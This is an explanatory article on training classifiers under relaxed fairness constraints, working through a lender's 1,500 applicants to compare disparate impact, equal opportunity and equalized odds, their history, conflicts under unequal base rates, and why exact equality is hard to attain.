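# Training classifiers under relaxed disparate impact and equal opportunity constraints

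## What the two criteria measure

Disparate impact and equal opportunity are two statistical tests of whether a yes-or-no decision rule treats groups of people alike. Disparate impact compares how often the rule approves members of each group. Equal opportunity compares how often it approves the members of each group who merit approval, such as borrowers who would repay. Machine-learning researchers use both tests to audit finished systems and as constraints when training new ones. Exact equality between groups is rare in practice, so researchers usually relax the constraint by setting a tolerance, often written delta (δ), for how far apart the groups' rates may be.

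### A lender and its 1,500 applicants

A binary classifier takes the available facts about a person and returns one of two answers. A lender's classifier might use income, past debts and length of employment to decide whether to approve or refuse a loan. The lender wants to predict the true label, which is whether the applicant would repay. X stands for the facts, Y for the true label (1 for an applicant who would repay, 0 for one who would default) and Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval). Most classifiers first compute a score, roughly an estimate of how likely repayment is, and then approve everyone above a cut-off. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that the classifier with the lowest expected loss generally has this form.

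A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as race or sex, and a group is everyone who shares a value of it. In this example, the attribute S has two values, A and B. A lender has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 600 would repay, and 500 from group B, of whom 200 would repay. The lender's classifier sorts them as follows.

| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
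|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 480 | 80 | 140 | 45 |
| Refused | 120 | 320 | 60 | 255 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 200 | 300 |

Either test can be calculated from the eight counts of approved and refused applicants alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such tests "oblivious" because the result depends only on how often each combination of decision, true label and group occurs, not on how the classifier works. The example includes whether refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender never finds this out, so it would have to estimate the "refused" row.

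From the counts come five rates for each group.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers ÷ applicants | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 200/500 = 0.40 |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ applicants | 560/1,000 = 0.56 | 185/500 = 0.37 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved repayers ÷ repayers | 480/600 = 0.80 | 140/200 = 0.70 |
| False negative rate (FNR) | refused repayers ÷ repayers | 120/600 = 0.20 | 60/200 = 0.30 |
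| False positive rate (FPR) | approved defaulters ÷ defaulters | 80/400 = 0.20 | 45/300 = 0.15 |

The disparate impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, which here is 0.37 / 0.56 = 0.66. A ratio of 1 would mean equality. The FNR is 1 minus the TPR, so it carries the same information, but it can make a gap look larger. TPRs of 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B correspond to FNRs of 0.20 and 0.30, so a creditworthy applicant from B is one and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused. The classifier is also more lenient toward A's defaulters, with an FPR of 20% for A and 15% for B.

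Accuracy alone would not show any of this, because the classifier is right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants in A (80%) and 395 of the 500 in B (79%).

A group's approvals consist of its approved repayers and its approved defaulters, and that ties the rates together:

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

For A this gives 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56, and for B, 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.37. The selection rate depends on the base rate, but the definition of the TPR does not include it. The 19-point gap in selection rates comes partly from unequal treatment of applicants with the same true label and partly from the smaller share of repayers among B's applicants, and the disparate impact ratio combines both effects.

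In the lending example, the positive label always means repayment, but papers on credit differ on this convention. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, sets Y = 1 for a default, because an insurer or risk manager wants to predict the bad event. With that coding, the true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender correctly identifies, 0.80 in A and 0.85 in B. An off-the-shelf equal opportunity constraint would then equalise the treatment of defaulters and leave the repayers' rates of 0.80 and 0.70 unconstrained.

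### The exact criteria

Demographic parity is exact equality of selection rates, a disparate impact ratio of 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

In words, applicants from every group have the same probability of approval. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this condition statistical parity and describe it as requiring that approved applicants have the same demographics as the whole population. The lender does not meet it, because Group B makes up a third of the applicants but a quarter of those approved.

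Equal opportunity is exact equality of TPRs:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

Equal opportunity compares only applicants who would repay. Among them, the probability of approval must not depend on the group.

Equalized odds extends the requirement to both true labels:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

In equalized odds, the y = 1 equation is equal opportunity, and the y = 0 equation makes the false positive rates equal. Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity a "relaxation" of equalized odds because it drops the y = 0 equation. Elsewhere in this subject, "relaxation" means keeping an equation but allowing a tolerance in it.

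The lender meets none of the three criteria. If it keeps its decisions in A unchanged, demographic parity requires 280 approvals in B, 95 more than now, and any 95 people will do. Equal opportunity requires it to approve 160 of B's repayers, 20 more than now. Equalized odds also requires it to approve 20% of B's defaulters, which means 15 more bad loans. The lender could instead equalize the defaulters' approval rates by approving 20 fewer defaulters in A. The criteria require equal rates across the groups but don't set how high those rates must be, so a lender that refuses everybody satisfies all three.

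### Where the measures came from

Psychologists who studied educational and employment tests wrote down most of these criteria decades before computer scientists did. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had led people to ask whether admission and hiring tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces what followed. In 1971, Darlington briefly considered a rule that test scores should be uncorrelated with group, which is essentially demographic parity. In 1973, Cole defined a fair test as one with equal TPRs across groups. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds.

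Other definitions from those years have since fallen out of favor. Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who are qualified, should be the same in every group. For the lender, this ratio is 560/600 = 0.933 for A and 185/200 = 0.925 for B. The lender is therefore almost perfectly fair by Thorndike's standard, although the same eight counts give a disparate impact ratio of 0.66. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the research largely stopped soon after 1976, leaving several competing definitions and little clarity about when to prefer one to another.

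The ratio in use today comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. They generalised the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on employee selection, to any data set with a yes-or-no outcome. They divide the minority group's selection rate by the majority group's, and a result of 0.8 or less counts as disparate impact. They also use the ratio without applying a threshold.

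Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise their choice of denominator. The guideline compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, which need not be the largest. Dividing the lower rate by the higher avoids the problem, and gives the same ratio in the lending example because A is both larger and better treated. Watkins and colleagues also note that the ratio changes if one counts refusals instead of approvals. The lender refuses 44% of A and 63% of B, which gives a ratio of 0.44 / 0.63, or 0.70. A published "disparate impact ratio" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decision its author counted.

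In 2016, Hardt and colleagues introduced the names "equalized odds" and "equal opportunity" for criteria they proposed as alternatives to demographic parity, which they thought was a poor definition of fairness. Their main example was lending, where people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one.

The ratio can be computed by anyone who has the counts. Disparate impact liability is a legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, unless the employer or lender can justify it. Watkins and colleagues stress that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find liability. The law can also change while the ratio stays the same. According to the law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the US consumer finance regulator removed the doctrine from its equal-credit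 regulation effective July 21, 2026, and the lender's ratio would be 0.66 before and after that date.

### Why deleting the sensitive attribute secures neither criterion

Fairness through unawareness means leaving S out of the data so that the classifier cannot use it directly. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) defines a predictor as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. Such a predictor can still treat A and B differently by using other features that are correlated with S.

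Other columns in the data usually carry the same information as S, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings. Each column can carry very little. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States, too weak to identify anyone's sex by itself. But a browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose that two groups are equally large, and that each of n independent features follows a bell curve whose average differs between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. The best guess of someone's group from all n features is then right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 54% for one feature, 69% for twenty-five and 84% for a hundred. If the original classifier relied on S, one trained without S tends to reconstruct it from the remaining columns and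 make much the same decisions.

Some of the clues are hard to anticipate. Charpentier recounts that Noah Deneau searched anonymised records of New York taxi trips in 2015 for drivers who were inactive during Muslim prayer times, and picked out four who might fit the pattern. Deneau had no confirmation, but nobody designing a data set of taxi trips would have included a column for religion. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a more consequential case. St. George's Hospital Medical School built an automated screening system from the past decisions of human screeners, who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. Non-native speakers made more of those mistakes, and the system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection. The association persisted after the applicants' English had improved.

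Feldman and colleagues turned the connection between proxies and selection rates into a theorem, and the lender's numbers show how it works. Use the decisions backwards, to guess each applicant's group: A for everyone approved, B for everyone refused. The guess is wrong for 44% of A and 37% of B. The average of the two errors, the balanced error rate, is 40.5%, where a coin toss would score 50%. In general

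balanced error rate = (1 + selection rate of B − selection rate of A) / 2

so the further apart the selection rates, the more the decisions reveal about the group. If the lender had deleted S beforehand, that information can only have come from the other columns. With a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less, the balanced error rate is at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the less favoured group. Here the limit is 0.454, and 0.405 is comfortably under it. Read in reverse, the theorem gives the one situation in which deletion does guarantee a ratio above 0.8: the remaining columns must be so uninformative about the group that no method can predict it to within that error. Lending data will seldom be like that, and the theorem covers selection rates only, so it promises nothing about TPRs.

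A classifier can badly violate both criteria even when no column stands in for group membership and it uses only facts that bear directly on repayment. Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which repayment depends on wealth alone. Two people with the same wealth are equally likely to repay, whatever their group, and the lender ranks applicants by wealth. One group is richer on average. We can calculate from their numbers that the cut-off with the fewest errors approves about 98% of repayers in the richer group and 50% in the poorer one, with selection rates of about 92% and 8%. The gap among repayers arises because those in the poorer group more often have modest wealth, and the score is based only on wealth. Adding group membership to this lender's data would not change its best prediction for any applicant, so removing it cannot help either.

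The gap also appears in real credit scores. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. A cut-off of 620, a common requirement for prime-rate loans, corresponded to 82% of people not defaulting on any account. When they applied this cut-off to everyone, Black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default. The rule therefore violated equal opportunity even though it did not use race.

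Deleting the sensitive attribute S has its own drawbacks. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, cites several studies in which omitting sensitive attributes made models less accurate, and others in which it failed to reduce discrimination. A lender that deletes S entirely also cannot compute any of the rates in the second table, because each is a rate within a group, and so cannot train a classifier to bring them closer together. The lender needs to keep S at least in its training and test data, even if the finished classifier never takes it as an input.

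## Choosing between the two criteria

The lender can train its classifier toward equal selection rates or toward equal true positive rates. The two goals lead to different decisions because 60% of applicants in group A would repay, compared with only 40% in group B. The choice between them depends largely on whether the lender's repayment records are reliable and on why the base rates differ.

### Why unequal base rates create a conflict

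The conflict follows from the identity in the lending example, selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, so that A and B have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting B's identity from A's leaves

gap in selection rates = (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. When TPR = FPR, the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about repayment.

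A perfect classifier, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, approves 60% of A and 40% of B, a ratio of 0.67. A classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups approves 56% and 44%, a ratio of 0.79, so it meets equalized odds exactly but falls short of a ratio of 0.8. Errors bring the selection rates closer together because they reduce the effect of the difference in base rates. With the TPR held at 0.80, the lender could raise the ratio to 0.8 by approving about 23% of defaulters in both groups instead of 20%.

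The identity also separates the lender's actual 19-point gap in selection rates into two parts. If B had A's TPR and FPR, its selection rate would be 0.44 instead of 0.37, so 7 points come from different treatment of applicants with the same true label and the other 12 come from the difference in base rates. Equal opportunity would close 4 of the 7 points by raising B's TPR to 0.80, while demographic parity requires the lender to close all 19.

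Equal opportunity does not constrain FPRs, so a lender can satisfy both it and demographic parity. If A's rates stayed the same, B would need a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40. The lender would then approve 120 of B's defaulters, up from 45.

Unequal base rates rule out other combinations too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) summarises two proofs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proves that if base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both error rates as well as predictive values, such as the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. Under the equalized-odds classifier above, for example, 14% of A's loans and 27% of B's would default. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for calibrated scores. A score is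 calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group. Unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, such a score cannot have the same average for repayers in both groups and also the same average for defaulters in both groups.

This conflict was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of African Americans as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The developers replied that the tool's predictive values were equal across races. Both claims could be true because the groups' rearrest rates differed.

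### What speaks for and against each criterion

A perfect predictor satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ, which Hardt and colleagues considered a serious flaw of demographic parity. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, demographic parity would force it either to make 100 loans to B's defaulters or to refuse 200 of A's repayers. A ratio floor of 0.8 would reduce the 100 bad loans to 40 but would still rule out the perfect predictor.

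Demographic parity also doesn't constrain which members of each group are approved. Ariel Procaccia's 2026 Harvard lecture notes, also titled *Fairness in Machine Learning*, give an example with two qualified and two unqualified people in each group. The classifier is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, but it satisfies demographic parity because it approves half of each. Hardt and colleagues point out that a milder version can arise unintentionally when one group has little training data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for each of its eight data sets, because differences in error rates may not show up in selection rates.

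Hardt and colleagues also argue that their criteria improve incentives. A lender with poor data on B refuses many applicants from B who would repay, and the harm falls on those applicants. Once the lender must equalise the TPRs, poor prediction costs it money, so it has a reason to collect better data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt this, because worse predictions can also equalise error rates. They took COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, and blurred the risk scores of black defendants by averaging the scores of low-risk and high-risk people. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Wrongful detention rates became equal across race when the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 that random scores would give. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*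 (2026) cites a model by Fu and colleagues in which requiring "impact parity" reduces firms' incentive to invest in accuracy and can leave everyone worse off. So a fairness constraint could strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in accuracy, depending on whether better or worse data is the cheaper way to reach equality.

The main weakness of equal opportunity is that it relies on the label. Suppose the records wrongly list 50 of B's 200 repayers as defaulters, perhaps because a collection agency reported B's late payments more readily. A classifier that approves 120 of the remaining 150 and refuses the 50 has a measured TPR of 0.80 for B, the same as A's, but its real TPR for B is 0.60. The classifier would satisfy the constraint during training, and nothing in the data would reveal the problem.

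The label may also be missing for some applicants. Lenders see repayment only for the loans they made, so the example lender's files would have no repayment record for 120 of A's 600 repayers and 60 of B's 200. Its current TPR measured on those files would be 1 in both groups, because it approved every known repayer. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using the randomness in human decisions. If some loan officers are more lenient than others, their extra approvals show how similar applicants fare. A lender can also approve a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, though it has to pay for the defaults.

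Demographic parity needs no labels, so a lender can check it on the day it makes its decisions, and errors in the repayment records cannot distort the result. This is an advantage where the available label is a past manager's rating or an arrest record. But demographic parity also ignores all information about who is qualified, even when that information is accurate.

### The argument that parity harms the people it should protect

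Corbett-Davies and Goel object to both criteria and start instead from the costs and benefits of each decision. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial weighs the cost of detention against the benefit of preventing a crime. If these are the same for everyone, the best rule is to detain people whose risk exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. A judge willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the cut-off at 25% for defendants of every group.

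A single cut-off usually produces unequal error rates, because risk is spread differently within each group. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Fairness at the cut-off depends on whether everyone faces the same standard, but error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off. In a lending example from Procaccia's notes, applicants' repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0.5 and 1 in the other. Among applicants who would repay, a bank that lends to everyone above 0.75 refuses about 56% in the first group and 42% in the second. To bring the first group's rate down to 42%, the bank would have to lower its cut-off there to about 0.65. It would then approve some people in the first group with a 65% chance of repaying while refusing some in the second with a 74% chance.

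The same thing happens with the Broward County data, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Release corresponds to approval here, and a defendant who would not reoffend corresponds to a repayer, so equal opportunity means detaining the same share of non-reoffenders in each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel start from a single cut-off of 25% and calculate that the optimal cut-offs are 17% and 31% under equal opportunity, and 16% and 31% under demographic parity. The lower cut-off must be the one for white defendants. The paper assigns it to black defendants when giving the numbers, but its explanation fits only the reverse: courts would detain white defendants who pose too little risk and release black defendants who pose too much, and the victims of the resulting crimes would mostly live in black communities.

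In a longer version with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to cases where people disagree about the goal. A college might want both well-prepared students and a diverse class, and admissions officers might weigh these differently. They prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy that is worse than some available alternative under every weighting. The college could have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. They add that the spirit of their critique applies to approximate constraints too. A tolerance reduces the damage because it lets the cut-offs stay closer together.

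There are two main replies to this argument, and Corbett-Davies and Goel concede part of each. The first is that it assumes accurate risk estimates. They call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle in the field, and a single cut-off on biased scores doesn't hold everyone to the same standard. They suggest using a better label, such as arrests for violent crime, which seem less racially skewed than drug arrests. Where no better label exists, their preferred rule relies on a biased label, as equal opportunity does.

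The other reply is that decisions have effects beyond the person concerned. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that lending standards that differ by group might improve the long-run distribution of wealth. They also cite a model by Hu and Chen in which group-specific hiring thresholds encourage an under-represented group to invest in training, until the thresholds are no longer needed. They argue only that equalising a statistic is not a good way to find the right standards. This seems correct, but the alternative requires a decision-maker to estimate those wider effects and state how much each is worth, which is much harder than checking a ratio.

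### What happens to borrowers afterwards

A loan can hurt the person who receives it, because a default damages their credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending to see when each criterion helps a disadvantaged group. An applicant with credit score x repays with probability ρ(x). Repayment raises the score by c₊ points and default changes it by c₋, a negative number, so the expected change from a loan is

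Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The group's average change is the sum of Δ(x) over its scores, weighted by the share of the group with each score and how often the bank approves people with that score. The model assumes that refused applicants' scores stay the same on average, and that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score.

The bank approves applicants with the highest scores first. As it lends to more of the group, the average change in the group's scores rises to a peak and then falls, because the additional borrowers are more likely to default. The change can even become negative. A bank that only maximises profit stops at or before the peak, so it never lowers the group's average score. A fairness constraint helps the group if it increases lending a little beyond that point, but harms the group if it increases lending too much.

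Liu and colleagues work out when each happens. Demographic parity lowers the disadvantaged group's average score if that group is a small enough share of the population and lending to it at the rate the bank prefers for the other group would lower its score. The bank then earns most of its profit from the larger group, so it keeps that group's rate nearly fixed and raises the smaller group's to match. Equal opportunity can also lower the score through too much lending. In some cases only demographic parity does, for example when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is shifted lower, given further conditions on repayment and group size. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, if the unconstrained bank already approves a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's.

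They then ran the model on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. A repaid loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150, so borrowers gained on average if their chance of repaying was above two-thirds. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, the bank could expect a profit only if that chance was above 80%. In that case, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When a default cost the bank ten times as much, neither criterion lowered the average. Liu and colleagues chose the point values and the cost ratios, so the simulation shows that the harm can occur with realistic scores but not how often it does.

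Demographic parity requires the example lender to approve 95 more applicants in B if A's approvals stay unchanged, but only 60 of B's refused applicants would repay. Even if the lender found all 60, the other 35 would default, and under the same point values the 95 new borrowers would lose a net total of 750 points. A ratio floor of 0.8 requires only 39 more approvals. If all 39 went to applicants who would repay, they would gain a total of 2,925 points.

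Liu and colleagues also found that measurement error strengthens the case for constraints, because a bank that systematically underestimates a group's scores lends to too few of its members. If the bank can predict outcomes well, they suggest dropping both criteria and directly maximising the improvement in the group's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated many rounds of lending in a population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on an income data set. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and people in wealthier or more frequently approved groups apply more often. When the lender was trained with a penalty on the TPR gap, the final wealth gap was 1,087, compared with 1,181 when it was trained only for profit. The first figure had a standard deviation of 332 across ten runs, so the two are hard to tell apart. Penalizing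 the wealth gap itself reduced it to 47, and the lender earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

The TPR covers only people who apply. In the simulation, men started out wealthier and eventually filed four times as many applications as women. The share of women receiving a loan in each episode fell from a peak of around 5–7% to 1.8%, while the lender continued to treat male and female applicants nearly equally. However, defaulting doesn't make borrowers poorer in this simulation, so it cannot test the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues described. Palit and colleagues report that an earlier simulation by D'Amour and colleagues found long-term harm to the disadvantaged group under equal opportunity but none under profit maximisation. In a bail simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), two learning algorithms reached equal opportunity by denying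 bail to everyone.

### What the choice depends on

The first question is whether the label is trustworthy. Repayment is close to what a lender wants to know, so equal opportunity is a good criterion for lending if the lender can also estimate repayment for refused applicants. An arrest is a poorer measure of crime because it also depends on where police patrol. If the label mostly records earlier discrimination, equalising true positive rates preserves the old judgement of who was qualified, and constraining selection rates is safer.

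The harm from a wrongful refusal also matters. Equal opportunity equalises the chance of wrongful refusal for qualified people across groups, which makes it attractive when refusal means losing a home or remaining in jail. It doesn't equalise the harm, which may be worse in a group with fewer other lenders to turn to. The harm from a wrongful approval matters more under demographic parity, because the lender may have to approve many unqualified people to satisfy it. Wrongful approvals are more harmful in lending, where an unaffordable loan can damage someone's credit for years, than in selecting people for job interviews, where a mistake wastes an afternoon.

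The hardest question is whether base rates differ for reasons the decision-maker should offset. Hardt and colleagues prove that situations with different causes can produce identical statistics, so a decision-maker can't answer this from the counts alone. If B's applicants repay less often because banks long refused them credit, a lender may reasonably accept some losses to change that, and a selection-rate constraint is one way to commit to it. If the cause is low current income, more loans may just mean more defaults, and a grant or a lower interest rate would do more good.

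## Why exact equality is hard to achieve

After picking a criterion, the lender could require the two groups' rates to be equal. Some useless classifiers meet this requirement, including those that refuse everyone or approve everyone. Hardt and colleagues point out that deciding without looking at the applicant also meets it. For example, a lender that approves each applicant with probability 0.30 has an expected selection rate, TPR and FPR of 0.30 in both groups. Equal rates are much harder to get from a classifier that also predicts repayment.

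### Whole numbers of people

Suppose 7 people in one group and 11 in the other would repay. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same applicant, so it approves a whole number of these people in each group, j of the 7 and k of the 11. The TPRs are then j/7 and k/11, which are equal only if 11j = 7k. Because 7 and 11 share no factor, j has to be 0 or 7, so the TPRs are either both 0 or both 1. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with groups of 2 and 3.

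In general, the possible common TPRs are the multiples of 1/g from 0 to 1, where g is the largest number that divides both groups' counts of qualified people. The example lender has 600 and 200 repayers, so g is 200 and the possible common TPRs are half a percentage point apart. If one of A's repayers withdraws, the counts become 599 and 200, which have no common factor above 1, so the only possible common TPRs are 0 and 1. The lender's treatment of the groups hasn't changed, so it would be odd to give this obstacle much moral weight.

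Near-equality is easier to achieve. Approving 5 of the 7 and 8 of the 11 leaves a gap of 1.3 percentage points. Whatever the TPR in the larger group, some whole number of approvals in the smaller group matches it to within half a person, which is about 7 points in a group of 7 but only a quarter of a point in a group of 200.

Having more applicants doesn't make exact equality easier to achieve if many of them have identical records. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example that can be worked through with 800 applicants. All 400 in group A have the same record, and 300 of them would repay. In group B, 200 have that record too, and 100 of those would repay. The other 200 in B have a different record and would all default. A deterministic classifier must approve all of A or none of it, so under demographic parity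 it must approve everyone or refuse everyone, making 400 mistakes either way. If the lender may randomize, it can approve a random half of A and the 200 people in B with the same record as A. The selection rate is then 0.50 in both groups, with 300 expected mistakes. Without any constraint, the minimum is 200.

Equal opportunity requires no extra mistakes in this example. Approving all of A and the better half of B gives both groups a true positive rate (TPR) of 1 and makes 200 mistakes.

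Agarwal and Deshpande also prove that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity needs to randomize decisions for at most one set of equally scored applicants in each group. The more finely the score separates applicants, the fewer of them receive a random decision.

### Equal in the sample, unequal in the population

The lender wants equal rates among future applicants, and its 1,500 past applicants are only a sample. Suppose the true TPR is exactly 0.80 in both groups. With 600 and 200 repayers, the standard error of the observed difference is

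√(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.033

About 95% of such samples would have a gap of 6 points or less in either direction, and the average gap would be 2.6 points. Only about one sample in 50 would have exactly equal rates, so a lender that insisted on equality in its sample would reject this classifier 98% of the time. It could also accept a classifier whose true rates are several points apart. Three-quarters of the variance comes from B's 200 repayers, so collecting more data on A would barely help.

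The measured gap is also too large on average, because people usually report its absolute value, in which positive and negative errors don't fully cancel. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that several common summaries of group disparities have this upward bias, and that it grows as groups get smaller. If ten groups each had 50 qualified people and a true TPR of 0.80, the highest and lowest observed TPRs would typically differ by about 17 percentage points. Groups of that size are common when researchers combine attributes. In the Adult income data, a standard benchmark, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer who doesn't account for this bias may retrain a model that needed no correction and make it worse for everyone.

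Training adds a further problem, because it searches through many classifiers for one that does well on the sample. Woodworth and colleagues construct an example where this fails. One candidate makes mistakes at the same small rate in every group, so its true rates are equal. Many others are perfect except that they wrongly refuse a small share of one group's repayers. With enough of these candidates, at least one will probably make no mistakes in the sample by luck, which gives it equal rates there. Training under an equality constraint then picks it over the candidate whose true rates are equal. The true gap between groups that training can miss in this way grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks as the sample includes more of the affected repayers.

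How much data would settle the matter for a classifier that is already trained? Woodworth and colleagues analyse a simple test for equalized odds. It takes the larger of the observed TPR and FPR gaps and raises an alarm if that exceeds ε/2. With probability at least 1 − η, the test stays silent when the true gaps are zero and raises the alarm when one of them is at least ε, provided the number of people in the sample satisfies

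n > 16 ln(32/η) / (ε²p)

Here p is the population share of the rarest combination of group and true label. For the lender, that combination is B's repayers, so p is 200/1,500, or about 0.133. The formula then requires about 78,000 applicants to tell a gap of zero from one of 10 points with 95% confidence. That sample size gives a cautious guarantee that covers all four rates and any classifier. The normal approximation used above suggests that about 2,500 applicants would be enough for the TPRs alone.

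Because the required sample size is proportional to 1/ε², halving the gap to be detected quadruples the sample, and the requirement grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The test is also not guaranteed to detect true gaps between zero and ε. So no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero, although a confidence interval can show that it is probably small.

### What one cut-off can do

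Even with unlimited data, a lender might find no good classifier with equal rates among those it is willing to use. A single cut-off equalises the TPRs only if the same share of each group's repayers scores above it. In the earlier example where repayment depends on wealth alone, no common cut-off does this, because repayers' scores follow the same bell curve in both groups but shifted two standard deviations higher in the richer one.

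If the lender may use group membership when it decides, it can set a separate cut-off for each group. With continuous scores, it can always achieve equal opportunity by adjusting B's cut-off until B's TPR matches A's. It can achieve demographic parity the same way by matching selection rates, and neither criterion requires randomized decisions.

Equalized odds is harder because both TPR and FPR have to match across groups. As the lender lowers the cut-off for one group, that group's TPR and FPR rise together and trace out its ROC curve. The lender can satisfy equalized odds with fixed cut-offs only where the groups' curves meet. In the wealth example the curves coincide, so cut-offs two standard deviations apart can give a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16% in both groups. Other curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. With more than two groups,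 *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) considers it highly unlikely that all the curves share any other point.

Randomising some decisions lets the lender reach points below each curve. The example lender currently has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in A, and a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.15 in B. It could refuse a random 11.3% of the applicants it now approves in A, and approve a random 3.2% of those it now refuses in B. Both groups would then have an expected TPR of 0.71 and an expected FPR of 0.18, which satisfies equalized odds.

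The losses are large for such a small adjustment in B. On average, 54 repayers in A would lose their loans, while 2 more repayers and 8 more defaulters in B would get loans. The lender would classify about 1,144 of the 1,500 applicants correctly, down from 1,195. Better cut-offs on the underlying score might reduce these losses.

*Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) proves that any classifier with some predictive value can be turned into a randomised one that satisfies equalized odds and still has some predictive value. The paper also gives conditions for a deterministic classifier to satisfy equalized odds with unlimited data. These conditions nearly restate the definition, but they show how unlikely a classifier chosen for accuracy is to meet the criterion by accident.

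If applicants' incomes are recorded to the cent, a lender could replace the coin toss with a deterministic rule, such as approving borderline applicants whose income ends in 50 cents or more. The cents are arbitrary, so an applicant refused under this rule has the same complaint as one who lost a coin toss.

Agarwal and Deshpande note that a randomised classifier can give the same person different answers on different days, and a refused applicant could exploit this by applying again. Tang and Zhang doubt that randomness is acceptable in high-stakes decisions. Researchers still use it. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) randomise between cut-offs within each group, but choose the mixture that changes the fewest original decisions.

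For some populations, even separate cut-offs and coin tosses don't produce a useful classifier. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for equal opportunity, shown here with 800 applicants.

| | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| A, weaker record | 200 | 150 |
| A, stronger record | 200 | 160 |
| B, weaker record | 300 | 135 |
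| B, stronger record | 100 | 75 |

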